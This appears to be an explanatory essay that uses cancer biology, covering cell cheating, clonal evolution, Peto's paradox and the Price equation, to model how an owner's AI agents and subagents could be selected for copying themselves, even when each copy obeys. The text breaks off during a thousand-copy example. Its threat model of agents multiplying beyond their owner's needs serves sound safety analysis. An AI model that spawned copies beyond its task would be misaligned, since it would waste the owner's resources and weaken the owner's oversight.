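# Cancer as a model of runaway selection among an owner's AI agents

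## What does it mean to call cancer a breakdown of cooperation?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells multiply more than the body needs and invade other tissue. Tumour cells descend from the same fertilised egg as the healthy cells around them, but differ from them because of mutations (changes in DNA) acquired during the body's lifetime. Many evolutionary biologists therefore describe cancer as a breakdown of cooperation, in which a lineage (a cell and all its descendants) grows at the expense of the body.

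A similar problem could arise in artificial intelligence (AI). A person or company can now run many copies of one AI model, and some of those copies can start further copies. If the kinds of copy that multiply fastest became the most common, the population might grow larger than its owner has any use for, even though no copy had disobeyed an order. Whether that can happen depends on how selection works, and cancer is the best-studied case of selection inside a system whose parts are supposed to work together.

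### What cells give up, and how cancer cells cheat

Most cells in an adult body do one job and rarely or never divide. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, point out that only stem cells (which replenish a tissue) and their immediate descendants divide freely, along with cells in a few tissues such as the liver that regenerate readily. The body restricts division in all other cells, even in skin and intestine, where cells wear out quickly. Ordinary body cells also leave no descendants after the body dies, because only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can pass genes to offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, therefore classes body cells as altruists in the technical sense, because they forgo offspring of their own and so help the germ line to reproduce.

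This restraint is a large part of what biologists mean by cooperation among cells. They define cooperation by its effects, so cells cooperate when they pass on benefits or coordinate their activity in ways that raise the fitness of the whole organism. Fitness is the average number of successors that a type leaves. Aktipis and colleagues sort the cooperation that a complex body needs into five "foundations" and match each to a way cancer cells cheat.

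| Foundation | In a healthy body | In cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained proliferation | Cells divide in response to growth signals, and overlapping checks stop a cell that divides out of turn | Cells keep dividing without the normal signals and escape the usual limit on the number of divisions |
| Controlled cell death | Damaged or surplus cells destroy themselves through a built-in programme, apoptosis | Cells survive damage that would normally trigger the programme |
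| Division of labour | Cells mature into specialised types | Cells fail to mature, or lose their specialisation, and form a disorganised mass |
| Resource allocation | Vessels bring oxygen and nutrients to cells that could not get enough by diffusion | Cells emit signals that draw new blood vessels towards them |
| Upkeep of the shared environment | Cells maintain the protein scaffolding between them, and the body clears waste and dead cells | Cells break down the scaffolding with enzymes and acidic waste |

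Aktipis and colleagues call cheating on cell division and death "demographic", and cheating on labour, resources and environment "economic". This distinction is useful for any comparison with software because demographic cheating directly changes which lineages make up the population, while economic cheating changes the conditions in which all of them live.

The scheme comes from a survey of cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. Corals, for instance, develop smooth white tumours that grow fast, lack specialised cells, destroy the normal structure and form extra feeding canals. In one group of Philippine corals, 39% had them. The survey found excess growth or survival, together with disrupted specialisation, in every branch of life where it found cancer-like growths, but it found cheating on resources and on the environment only in animals and plants. The evidence is fairly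 weak, because the survey mostly inferred the kind of cheating from what a growth looked like, and a lump alone is often not enough to tell whether its cells divided too much or died too little. The gaps in fungi and algae may also exist only because few people have looked.

Ten years later, several of the same researchers added a sixth foundation, proximity maintenance, in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025). Cells have to stay together to benefit from cooperating, and they usually do this by sticking to one another after division. Invasion and metastasis (the spread of a cancer to distant sites) are forms of cheating on this requirement. The 2015 scheme had classed invasion as damage to the environment, because invading cells often disrupt the membrane beneath their tissue, but it fit that category poorly. Because healthy cells stay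 together, they cannot move away from a cheating neighbour, so a body needs ways to detect and remove cheaters where they are.

Maley and colleagues also amended the original five. Single-celled organisms already slow their division when conditions are bad or they are crowded. Multicellular bodies added regulation by signals from the group, for the group's benefit, even when this harms the individual cell. On this view, a healthy tissue may contain a lot of rapid division, and the trouble starts when the body's signals no longer control it.

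### Cheating without intent

Aktipis and colleagues define "cheating" as breaking shared rules, including genetically encoded behaviour, in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. They add that they do not mean an evolved strategy, and biologists who use the term are careful to say that it is not an accusation. A cell needs no goal to cheat in this sense. A mutation disables a gene that would have halted division, the cell divides more often than its neighbours, and its descendants inherit the broken gene and do the same.

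Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, use "selfish" in the same conventional way and write that "there is no cleverness in the way cancers arise and evolve". They also doubt that cancer cells belong with other cheats, since a tumour normally dies with its host, and how well the cooperation account fits cancer is still disputed. Aktipis takes cheating more literally, writing in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that it "is not merely a metaphor for cancer". Her claim is about what cancer cells do to the cells around them, so it can be true even if they have no intentions.

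### Three conditions for natural selection

The reason cheating lineages spread is natural selection, and natural selection needs surprisingly little. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differences in reproduction: some kinds survive or reproduce at higher rates than others.
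- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates.

While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. Lewontin stressed that the conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would serve as well as genes, and that they do not require scarcity. Selection occurs between two strains of bacteria if one divides faster, even when they have more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 30 minutes and the other every 40, starting from equal numbers. After ten hours the faster strain has doubled 20 times and the slower one 15 times, so the faster outnumbers the slower by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The slower strain has grown more than 30,000-fold but makes up only 3% of the population.

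Selection can also act on molecules that are not alive. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them and the necessary building blocks. Copying errors produced variants, and some of these spread. When the mixture contained a chemical that interfered with copying, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and a change in the environment can create or remove an advantage.

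Body cells meet all three conditions for natural selection, according to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025), although *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports doubts about how typical a case they are. Errors in copying DNA create variation, daughter cells inherit the errors, and a few speed up division or prolong survival. Most make no real difference. In a flat sheet of tissue, for example, even a cell with a helpful mutation may gain nothing until space appears beside it. Healthy tissue also contains cells with cancer-related mutations, and these do not always lead to a tumour.

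Selection among cells can be part of healthy growth. Lewontin counted wound repair as a case of it, because certain cells temporarily out-reproduce the rest and then return to their usual rate. In a tumour, the feedback that would slow them down has failed. "Runaway selection" here means selection that keeps favouring faster copying after it has stopped serving the body. (Biologists also use "runaway" in a different sense, for Ronald Fisher's theory of mate choice.) Laplane and colleagues suggest that cancer-like processes can occur at any level of organisation where the parts reproduce so freely that they compromise the whole.

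### Why near-identical cells can still come into conflict

If selection favours cells that divide faster, it is puzzling that bodies hold together for decades. Much of the answer lies in relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a given gene through common descent. For full siblings it is one half. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours a gene for helping others when

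*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper in lost offspring, *b* the gain to the recipient in extra offspring, and *r* the relatedness between them. Cells that have just descended from a single egg are clones, so *r* equals 1 and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*. Restraint is favoured whenever it helps the germ line more than it costs the cell that stops dividing, since the germ line carries the same gene for restraint. Bourke concludes that the first multicellular bodies had no internal conflict to resolve. They contained few cells, and mutations among them would have been negligibly rare.

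Mutation undoes this alignment one gene at a time. The *r* in Hamilton's rule refers to the gene that controls the behaviour in question, not the whole genome. Howe and colleagues explain that a new mutation is absent from every other cell in the group, so relatedness at that gene is zero. This makes the left side of the inequality zero, so no benefit to the rest of the body can offset even a small cost to the mutant. Two cells can therefore be almost identical and still be in conflict over whether to divide. Most mutations have little effect on a cell's success, and those that harm the cell tend to disappear with it. The dangerous ones help the cell but harm the body, and they have more chances to arise in a body with more cells and more cell divisions.

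Starting each generation from a single cell restores the alignment, because every cell of the offspring begins with the same genes. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* skips this step. Its body forms when separate cells crawl together, and some of those cells die to build a stalk that lifts the others, as spores, off the ground. Average relatedness in wild groups is 0.98, but even with so little genetic variation, selection can still favour lineages that produce more than their share of the spores.

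Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, concludes from cells, animals and human groups that even seemingly identical entities working for a common goal need some way to suppress conflict. AI copies are an obvious further case, but the biology provides no direct evidence about them.

### Owners, agents and obedient copies

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, running with instructions, tools and a task. Its owner is the person or organisation whose aims it is meant to serve. A copy is one running instance of an agent, and a subagent is a copy that another agent starts to do part of its task. Copies of one model can still behave differently, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, tools, and working context or memory.

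Subagents are now an ordinary feature of AI coding tools. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes one as an isolated instance of the company's model Claude that takes on a task and returns only the result. The user can ask for a subagent, but Claude can also delegate without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it decides when to do so by comparing the task with written descriptions of the available types. By default, a subagent runs on the same model as its parent and inherits its permissions. It can also start its own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation, unless the user withholds that ability. A single request can therefore produce several generations of subagents, most of which no person individually asked for.

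OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Subagents*, an earlier OpenAI documentation page, said that the company's coding agent, Codex, starts subagents only on explicit request. More recent documentation describes a setting called Ultra, in which ChatGPT may delegate suitable work on its own initiative.

Delegation of this kind makes it easy to lose track of whose aims count. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the term to models that direct other models. A parent agent may well be a principal in that sense, but it is not the owner, and a subagent can fully meet its parent's goal and still be of no use to the owner, who pays for both agents.

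Obedience is likewise a property of individual copies. A copy is obedient if it follows its instructions and stays within its permissions. Suppose an owner tells every agent to start helpers whenever that would speed up the work. One configuration typically starts two and another starts five, and both are reasonable readings of the instruction. If the helpers inherit their parent's habit and start helpers in turn, the second lineage will soon be much larger than the first, whether or not the extra copies accomplish anything. How far this would go in practice depends on what varies among copies, what helpers inherit, and what makes a copy stop running.

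*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argued that Lewontin's conditions would hold for populations of AI agents, but it focused on many agents acting in the world at large, which it likened to an invasive species. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) is closer to the present case. It simulates a farming economy in which agents built on language models, each guided by a written constitution, grow hops and barley and trade them to make beer. Sharing output with humans leaves an agent less to expand with, so selection works against constitutions that require sharing. The population therefore drifts away from human interests even if no agent defies its constitution. However, this result depends a good deal on the set-up, which makes sharing and expansion compete by design. The simulated agents also trade with one another, whereas an owner's agents would more often work under common direction.

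Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as breaking a rule and gaining fitness. Agents that obey their owner break no rule, but they may still gain fitness, and Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't involve rules. An owner's agents might therefore drift towards copying for its own sake even while every one of them follows orders.

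## How does selection among cells produce cancer, and why is cancer not more common?

Body cells meet Lewontin's conditions, so the mix of cells in a body changes over a lifetime, in healthy tissue as well as in tumours. This process, which biologists call somatic evolution, can lead to cancer but usually does not. An adult has roughly 40 trillion cells, yet 90% of cancers appear only after the age of 50 (Laconi, Marongiu and DeGregori, *Cancer as a disease of old age*, 2020). The harmless outcomes are relevant to AI agents because they show that a population can undergo selection and stay under control.

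### From one cell to a tumour

The standard account of how a tumour evolves comes from the pathologist Peter Nowell. Nowell (1976), in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, described a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. A change in one normal cell frees it from some of the usual controls on growth, so it gains an advantage over its neighbours.
2. Its descendants form a clone, a group of cells that share the change. The clone may expand at once or only after a long delay.
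3. New mutations arise within the clone. Nearly all the mutant cells die out, because their metabolism suffers or the immune system destroys them.
4. Occasionally a mutant outgrows both the normal cells and the rest of its own clone. Its descendants become the majority, and further mutations arise among them.
5. After several such rounds, some cells can invade nearby tissue and spread to distant sites. This ability is what makes a tumour malignant.

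At each step, a mutant cell only has to leave more descendants than the cells around it, so a tumour can escape the body's controls in stages. Some endocrine tumours, for example, need a particular hormone to grow at first and later grow without it.

Nowell had good evidence that most tumours start from one cell. Some women carry genes for two versions of the enzyme G6PD, one on each X chromosome. Each cell uses only one of the two chromosomes, so a patch of healthy tissue contains both versions. Tumours in these women typically contained only one version, as expected if each tumour grew from a single cell.

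The evidence for the later steps was weaker. In chronic granulocytic leukaemia, 85 to 90% of typical cases carried the same abnormal chromosome, the Philadelphia chromosome. In the disease's final phase, cells with further chromosome changes often became the majority. In some virus-induced sarcomas in rats, the cells gained an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12, and became less specialised as the changes built up. But most studies had examined each tumour only once, and Nowell acknowledged that a correlation between chromosome changes and malignancy did not prove that one caused the other.

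Nowell also argued that tumour cells become genetically unstable, meaning that each division is more likely to produce a new mutation than in normal cells. If so, a tumour's later steps can come faster than its first ones because selection has more variants to act on, although most of these variants still die.

### Why one mutation is rarely enough

The age at which people get cancer suggests that a cell usually needs several changes to become cancerous. In the 1950s, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll proposed that cells gather mutations at a steady rate and turn cancerous after six or seven "driver" events. A driver mutation makes a lineage grow relative to its neighbours. Other mutations, called passengers, don't benefit the clone that carries them.

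Suppose a cell acquires each of *k* necessary changes at a small constant rate *u* per year. By age *t*, its chance of having any particular change is about *ut*, and its chance of having all of them is about (*ut*)ᵏ. New cancers then appear at a rate proportional to *t*ᵏ⁻¹. If one change were enough, the yearly risk would be the same at every age. With seven changes, it rises with the sixth power of age, so an 80-year-old would face 2⁶, or 64, times the yearly risk of a 40-year-old.

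This simple version leaves out selection because it assumes that each cell acquires its mutations separately. A growing clone is likely to acquire the next mutation much sooner. Suppose a particular second mutation arises in one division out of a million. A lone cell with the first mutation, dividing only to replace itself, would need about a million divisions to acquire the second. A clone of a million such cells would produce, on average, one double mutant each time all its cells divide. Models that included clonal growth appeared soon after Armitage and Doll's and showed that the size and type of the expansion strongly affect how often cancer occurs.

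A body can therefore protect itself by slowing mutation, by limiting the growth of clones, or both. The biologist John Cairns argued in 1975 that evolution should have produced such protections, especially in tissues that renew themselves throughout life. *Dynamics of Cancer* (Frank, 2007) presents this argument and the later evidence. The lining of the human colon replaces itself at least once a week, or more than 3,000 times by the age of 60. About 90% of human cancers arise in epithelia, the surface layers of organs, and several epithelia are among the most frequently renewed tissues.

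Cairns thought that cancer is not more common largely because of how tissue is structured. A few long-lived stem cells renew the tissue, while most other cells soon die and their mutations are lost. The layout also keeps cell lineages apart. The human colon, for example, contains about ten million crypts, tiny pits that each have their own stem cells. A fast-dividing mutant may take over its own crypt but usually cannot spread into the next, so few cells carry its mutation and could acquire another. Cairns also pointed out that this layout gives a large advantage to any mutant that can spread between crypts.

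### Selected clones in healthy tissue

For decades researchers had to infer the early steps mainly from finished tumours. They can now sequence tiny samples of normal tissue and look for clones directly. To tell whether selection helped a clone grow, they compare mutations that change the protein a gene encodes with synonymous mutations, which leave it the same. Synonymous mutations should rarely affect a cell's success, so their frequency shows what chance alone would produce. If protein-changing mutations in a gene are much more common than this baseline predicts, clones carrying them must have grown more than the rest.

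Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin*, applied this method to normal eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73 who were having surgery for drooping lids. The team took 234 biopsies, each a few square millimetres at most, and sequenced 74 genes with known links to cancer. Between 18 and 32% of the cells carried driver mutations, at a density of about 140 per square centimetre. The five square centimetres they analysed held more mutations in the gene NOTCH1 than the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large research project, had found in over 5,000 tumours.

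Eyelids get a lot of sun, so they might have been a special case. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, therefore studied the oesophagus, which gets none. They cut the oesophageal lining of nine deceased organ donors, aged 20 to 75 and with no known history of oesophageal disease, into 844 small pieces and sequenced the same number of genes as in the eyelid study. In middle age, cells of the oesophagus carried about a tenth as many mutations as cells of sun-exposed skin, so the researchers expected far fewer driver mutations, but they found more than in skin. Selection favoured mutants of 14 genes, and in the older donors these clones covered much of the lining. The number of driver clones in a tissue evidently depends on how strongly selection acts there, and the total number of mutations is a poor guide to it.

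Both studies had very few donors. The largest survey so far is *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), which used cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers in a British twin study. Ordinary sequencing misses clones that make up less than about 1 to 5% of a mixed sample. Lawson and colleagues used a method that compares both strands of each DNA molecule and makes fewer than five errors per billion letters, so it can detect a mutation present in a single cell. In the lining of the mouth, they found 46 genes under positive selection and an estimated 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10 to 20% of the cells carried at least one driver mutation.

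*Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin*, a review, reports that clones with cancer-driver mutations have been found in nearly all normal tissues. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, report that most people also carry precancerous growths or small contained tumours in organs such as the prostate, thyroid or breast, and that these do not necessarily become malignant.

Most clones stay harmless partly because their cells have too few driver mutations. Martincorena and colleagues estimated an average of 0.27 drivers per cell in normal skin, against 2.7 per tumour in squamous-cell skin cancer, the type that most resembles the clones they found. Both counts cover only small changes in the 74 genes, so the tumour figure does not conflict with an estimate of six or seven events. Even one large clone that spanned six biopsies and carried drivers in two genes had not become a cancer.

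Another reason cancer is not more common is that clones slow down or stop growing. In the eyelid, clones with neutral mutations covered 0.15 square millimetres on average, and those with mutations in TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing, covered 0.33. That is a small difference for a mutation under strong selection. If the clones had kept growing exponentially, they would have become much larger, so their growth must have slowed early. In the cheek swabs, too, the largest clone in each person grows slowly or not at all. The share of cells with driver mutations still rises roughly in a straight line with age, because new small clones keep appearing.

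Lawson and colleagues also sequenced 371 blood samples from the same volunteers. In blood, unlike in the mouth, both the total share of mutant cells and the size of the largest clone rose almost exponentially with age. This difference would fit Cairns's argument about boundaries, because blood-forming cells do not sit in a continuous sheet like the lining of the mouth. But the study did not test that explanation, and something inside the cells may limit clones in the mouth instead.

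Success in competition is also a poor measure of danger, because a mutation can spread very well through a tissue and do little or nothing to cause cancer. The largest clones in the eyelid, averaging 0.69 square millimetres, had mutations in the gene FGFR3. The same mutations occur in about 40% of seborrhoeic keratoses, common skin growths that never become malignant.

The same caution should apply to AI agents. If an owner found that some configurations had become more common because they start more copies, that would be evidence of selection, but it would not show that the selection was runaway or that those configurations were the harmful ones. The owner would also need to know whether the configurations' growth levels off.

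### Competition between mutant clones

NOTCH1 is the most striking example of a gene whose mutants spread without an equal rise in cancer. It helps cells in surface tissues specialise. Cells that lose it outgrow their neighbours, perhaps because they are more likely to keep dividing. If the loss did not affect a cell's chance of becoming cancerous, NOTCH1 mutations should be about as common in cancers as in the normal tissue from which they grow. The comparison gives a different result in each of the three tissues.

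| Tissue | Normal cells with a NOTCH1 mutation | Squamous-cell cancers with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyelid skin (cancers from skin generally) | about 20% | 60% |
| Oesophagus, middle-aged and older donors | 30 to 80% in five people out of six | about 10% |
| Mouth, ages 65 to 85 (cancers of the head and neck) | about 10% | 16% |

Surprisingly, even if only 30% of oesophageal cells have the mutation, a mutant cell would be about a quarter as likely as any other to start a cancer if 10% of oesophageal cancers have it. TP53 shows the reverse pattern, with mutations in 5 to 10% of normal oesophageal cells but in more than 90% of the cancers. Taken at face value, these figures make a cell with a TP53 mutation at least 80 times as likely as another cell to start a cancer. The true ratio may be lower, since some cancers could acquire the mutation after they start growing.

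Martincorena and colleagues concluded that oesophageal cancers probably tend to arise from cells without NOTCH1 mutations, so clones with these mutations may protect the tissue. Because the lining has a limited area, these clones spread by displacing other cells, some of which might have been more dangerous. Mouse experiments support the idea that such clones displace other cells. When researchers blocked Notch signalling in a small fraction of oesophageal cells, those cells outcompeted their neighbours and colonised the lining.

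The human samples show each donor's tissue at a single moment, so they can't establish whether NOTCH1 clones push out TP53 clones in particular. The outcome also seems to depend on the tissue. *The dynamics of mutational selection in cutaneous squamous carcinogenesis* used clone size to measure fitness in mouse skin exposed to ultraviolet light. It found that cells with mutations in the mouse version of TP53 were the fittest throughout the experiment, while Notch1 mutants had a clear advantage only at eight weeks. In the human mouth, Lawson and colleagues interpreted the similar frequencies of NOTCH1 mutations in cancers and normal tissue as a sign that NOTCH1 clones are about as risky as unmutated cells. A protective effect is therefore plausible in the oesophagus but can't be assumed in other tissues.

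If the effect is real, treatments might lower the risk of cancer by reducing the proportion of high-risk clones in normal tissue, as Martincorena and colleagues suggest. Such treatments would change which mutants win, without needing to stop cells from mutating or competing.

### Peto's paradox

If any cell can start a cancer, an animal with more cells should get more cancer. The expected size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each of *N* cells independently has a chance *u* of starting a cancer during the animal's life. One cell stays harmless with probability 1 − *u*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *u*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one cancer is therefore

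1 − (1 − *u*)ᴺ

With *u* at one in a million, this comes to about 0.1% for 1,000 cells, 63% for a million, and more than 99.99% for ten million. Real bodies have many more cells than that, so *u* must be far smaller than one in a million, but the same arithmetic applies when one body is much larger than another.

Within a species, bigger individuals seem to have a higher risk of cancer. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze et al., 2022) cites evidence for this in humans and dogs. Between species the pattern largely disappears, a puzzle called Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. He pointed out in the 1970s that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get nearly as much extra cancer as these figures imply. If cancer takes several steps, lifespan matters even more than the number of cells. If six changes were necessary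 and each arose at the same yearly rate in both species, living 30 times as long would multiply the risk per cell by 30⁶, or about 730 million.

The obvious explanation is that *u* differs between species, because large and long-lived animals have evolved better defences. Elephants, the best-known example, have about 20 copies of the gene TP53, while humans have one. The gene's protein can stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or trigger its self-destruction, so extra copies may make an elephant's damaged cells quicker to die. Other species seem to have evolved different defences. Rickett's big-footed bat, which also gets little cancer, has reduced activity in several genes linked to the disease.

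Researchers have used zoo records to test the paradox across many species, with somewhat conflicting results. Vincze and colleagues found that an adult zoo mammal's risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of its species' body mass. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, which drew on 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, found that cancer was more common in species with a higher adult weight. Species varied enormously, with tumours, including benign ones, found in 63% of ferrets but in fewer than 0.4% of black-footed penguins.

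In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles, and found that larger species had more malignant tumours in all four groups. Earlier work had calculated the proportion of animals with cancer in each species, whereas Butler and colleagues modelled the number of cancers and adjusted for the number of post-mortems. Among birds and mammals, species whose ancestors had changed size faster had fewer cancers than others of the same size, which the researchers took as a sign that better defences had evolved along with large bodies. They estimated that this history cuts the Asian elephant's expected rate of malignancy by 56%, to that of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

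Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Butler and colleagues had misunderstood the paradox. They argued that Peto said only that large animals get much less cancer than their cell numbers predict, not that cancer is unrelated to size. They also objected to the measure of evolutionary speed, because a lineage that shrank quickly would score as high as one that grew quickly.

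Compton and colleagues have the better case on the main point. Butler and colleagues compare the Asian elephant with the long-haired fruit bat, and the elephant is more than 30,000 times as large. If each cell carried the same risk in both species, and 1% of the bats got cancer, practically every elephant would get it. A modest rise with size is far smaller than that. Butler and colleagues also found that a species' lifespan did not predict its cancer rate, so the longevity half of the puzzle remains, although they had lifespan data for fewer species. The 2025 work does overturn the simpler claim that size makes no difference at all.

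The zoo data are also rougher than the argument about them might suggest. Compton and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of Asian elephants with malignant tumours, 0.4% and 14.6%. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that the usual statistical methods often fail to account for uncertainty in the quantities they estimate.

Peto's formula also applies to other things that exist in many copies. If an owner ran 1,000 times as many agents, each with the same small, independent chance of founding a runaway lineage, that chance would have to fall about 1,000-fold to keep the overall risk the same. Large animals seem to have reduced the chance per cell in a similar way over millions of years of evolution. An owner can add agents much faster than that, and safeguards may not improve at the same pace.

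### Bad luck, exposure and the state of the tissue

Some tissues in one body get far more cancer than others, which defences that differ between species do not explain. Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein offered an explanation, later known as the "bad luck" hypothesis, that relates each tissue's cancer risk to the number of times its stem cells divide over a lifetime. Every division can introduce copying errors, even in a person with no harmful habits or inherited risk, so tissues with more divisions should get more cancer. Their model also allowed for outside exposures and inherited genes.

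Yusuf Hannun and colleagues replied with a model that gave a much larger role to exposures such as cigarette smoke and sunlight. Part of the disagreement arises because comparisons between tissues are easy to misread. Suppose a pollutant doubled the risk of cancer in every tissue. The correlation between cell divisions and cancer would be just as strong, but half of all cases would be avoidable. Differences in cell division can therefore explain why the colon gets more cancer than another organ without showing that most colon cancers are unavoidable.

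Laconi and colleagues object to both models because both assume that anything that causes cancer does so only through mutations. They argue that the state of the tissue determines which mutations are favoured. In young, healthy tissue, the existing stem cells are well suited to their surroundings, so most mutations that alter a cell's behaviour put it at a disadvantage. Age, smoke or inflammation can change those surroundings, for example by altering growth signals or reducing the oxygen supply. A mutation that was useless before may then help its cell grow, much as a change in the test tube gave one of Spiegelman's RNA variants an advantage.

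The main evidence for this view is the age pattern. Common cancers differ considerably in how many driver mutations they have and in the size of the stem-cell populations they grow from. If the accumulation of mutations set the timing, their incidence curves should differ too, but most of them look alike and rise steeply after 50. Lung cancer is far more common in smokers, but its incidence rises sharply after mid-life both in smokers and in people who have never smoked. According to Laconi and colleagues, smoking largely determines who gets lung cancer, but the timing depends largely on age.

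Their explanation for the timing is evolutionary. Natural selection favours maintaining a body through the years in which it is likely to reproduce, and has little effect on what happens later. Better maintenance also has a drawback. Mice with an enhanced system for recycling damaged cell parts live longer and have fewer diseases of old age, including cancer, but they need to eat more to keep the same weight. In the wild, the need for extra food could easily outweigh the benefits. On this account, the body's defences are good enough for its reproductive years, and selection never strongly favoured better ones.

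Some evidence contradicts the theory, or at least a simple form of it. Rodents given strong doses of carcinogens develop tumours in their first year, long before their tissues have aged. Laconi and colleagues answer that such doses are far more intense than those animals normally encounter. The cheek-swab study is harder to dismiss. If ageing steadily strengthened selection for mutant cells, clones in the mouth should expand faster in later life, but their growth levels off. The near-exponential growth of clones in blood fits the theory better. Ageing may matter mainly for the last steps towards cancer, which a survey of healthy cheeks would rarely detect.

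Some evidence that a cell's surroundings affect selection does not depend on age. *Selection of oncogenic mutant clones in normal human skin* (2020) found that the favoured mutations differ between parts of the body, with TP53 mutants doing especially well on the head. Ducasse and colleagues argue more broadly that cells which multiply too much do best where a disturbance has weakened the body's controls and resources are plentiful. They support this with a simple mathematical model and examples from ecology. For example, fertiliser makes plants less dependent on the fungi at their roots, which can favour fungal strains that take more than they give. However, studies of bacteria show that more resources can also make cooperation less of a burden and more common.

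Lawson and colleagues could partly separate the two effects because they had mutation counts and personal histories for their volunteers. Drinking raised the number of mutations in the mouth but produced fewer driver mutations than that rise would predict, apparently because the typical damage from alcohol falls mostly outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Smoking also added mutations, though a year of ageing added as many as smoking a pack a day for 2.8 years. Smokers also had more NOTCH1 clones than their mutation counts could explain, which suggests that smoke gives those clones an advantage as well as creating them. The link is only a correlation, but if it holds, an exposure can raise the number of driver clones without causing new mutations, by changing which existing mutants grow.

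## Can agents that all obey still be selected for copying?

When a clone spreads through healthy tissue, the tissue changes even if no cell alters its behaviour, because some kinds of cell become more common. An owner's agents could change in the same way without any of them disobeying. The argument needs four premises:

1. Variation: instructions leave room for choice, so copies can differ in how readily they start successors while all staying within the rules.
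2. Inheritance: a successor tends to behave like the copy that started it.
3. Unequal copying: copies that start successors more readily do in fact leave more of them.
4. A gap between copying and value: the things that determine how many successors a copy leaves are not the things its owner cares about.

When permitted behaviour varies between agents, is inherited by their copies and affects how often they are copied, it meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, and the population shifts towards agents that are copied more readily. This shift can be bad for the owner, because the agents copied most readily aren't necessarily the most valuable ones.

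Variation is the easiest premise to grant, since agents can reasonably read the same instruction about starting helpers in different ways. Inheritance depends on what agents pass on, which is an empirical question. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises, because an owner can influence both how copies get successors and how closely copying follows value.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates selection from every other cause of change in a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form, here with lighter notation:

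Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is any trait that can take a number. For an owner's agents, it could be the useful work a copy does in one cycle.
- Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average of *z* from one generation to the next.
- *w* is relative fitness, the number of successors a copy leaves divided by the population average, so *w* itself averages 1.
- Cov(*w*, *z*), the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if copies with more of the trait leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated.
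- E(*w*Δ*z*), the transmission term, covers differences between copies and their successors. Δ*z* is the difference for one copy, and the average gives more weight to copies with more successors.

Each copy contributes successors in proportion to *w*, so the new average of *z* is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), gives E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Since *w* averages 1, the first two terms equal E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

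If successors behave exactly like the copies they came from, Δ*z* is zero and the transmission term vanishes. *The Price Equation Program* points out that the whole change in the average is then Cov(*w*, *z*). A population's average can therefore rise or fall without any member's behaviour changing. An owner who tested one copy of each type before and after the shift would find that each type behaved the same.

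Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. An owner can therefore stop a harmful shift in the trait by making the copies alike, breaking the link between the trait and the number of successors, or changing successors enough for the transmission term to offset selection.

Gardner argues that the equation is valuable as a general definition of selection, although he accepts that it predicts nothing by itself, since it follows from definitions. Some critics consider it empty and compare it to a footballer who says his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". An owner can use the equation to identify what to measure, but a prediction also needs numbers for how many successors each type leaves.

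### A thousand copies that break no rule

Suppose an owner can run 1,000 copies at a time and the work comes in cycles. At the end of each cycle, every copy hands over to its successors, which run with the same configuration. At first, 990 copies are type L and leave an average of 1.0 successor each. The other ten are type H. Their instructions permit them to open follow-up tasks, and they sometimes do. Each follow-up task needs its own copy, so type H copies leave an average of 1.1 successors each. If there are more than 1,000 successors, the system picks 1,000 of them at random.

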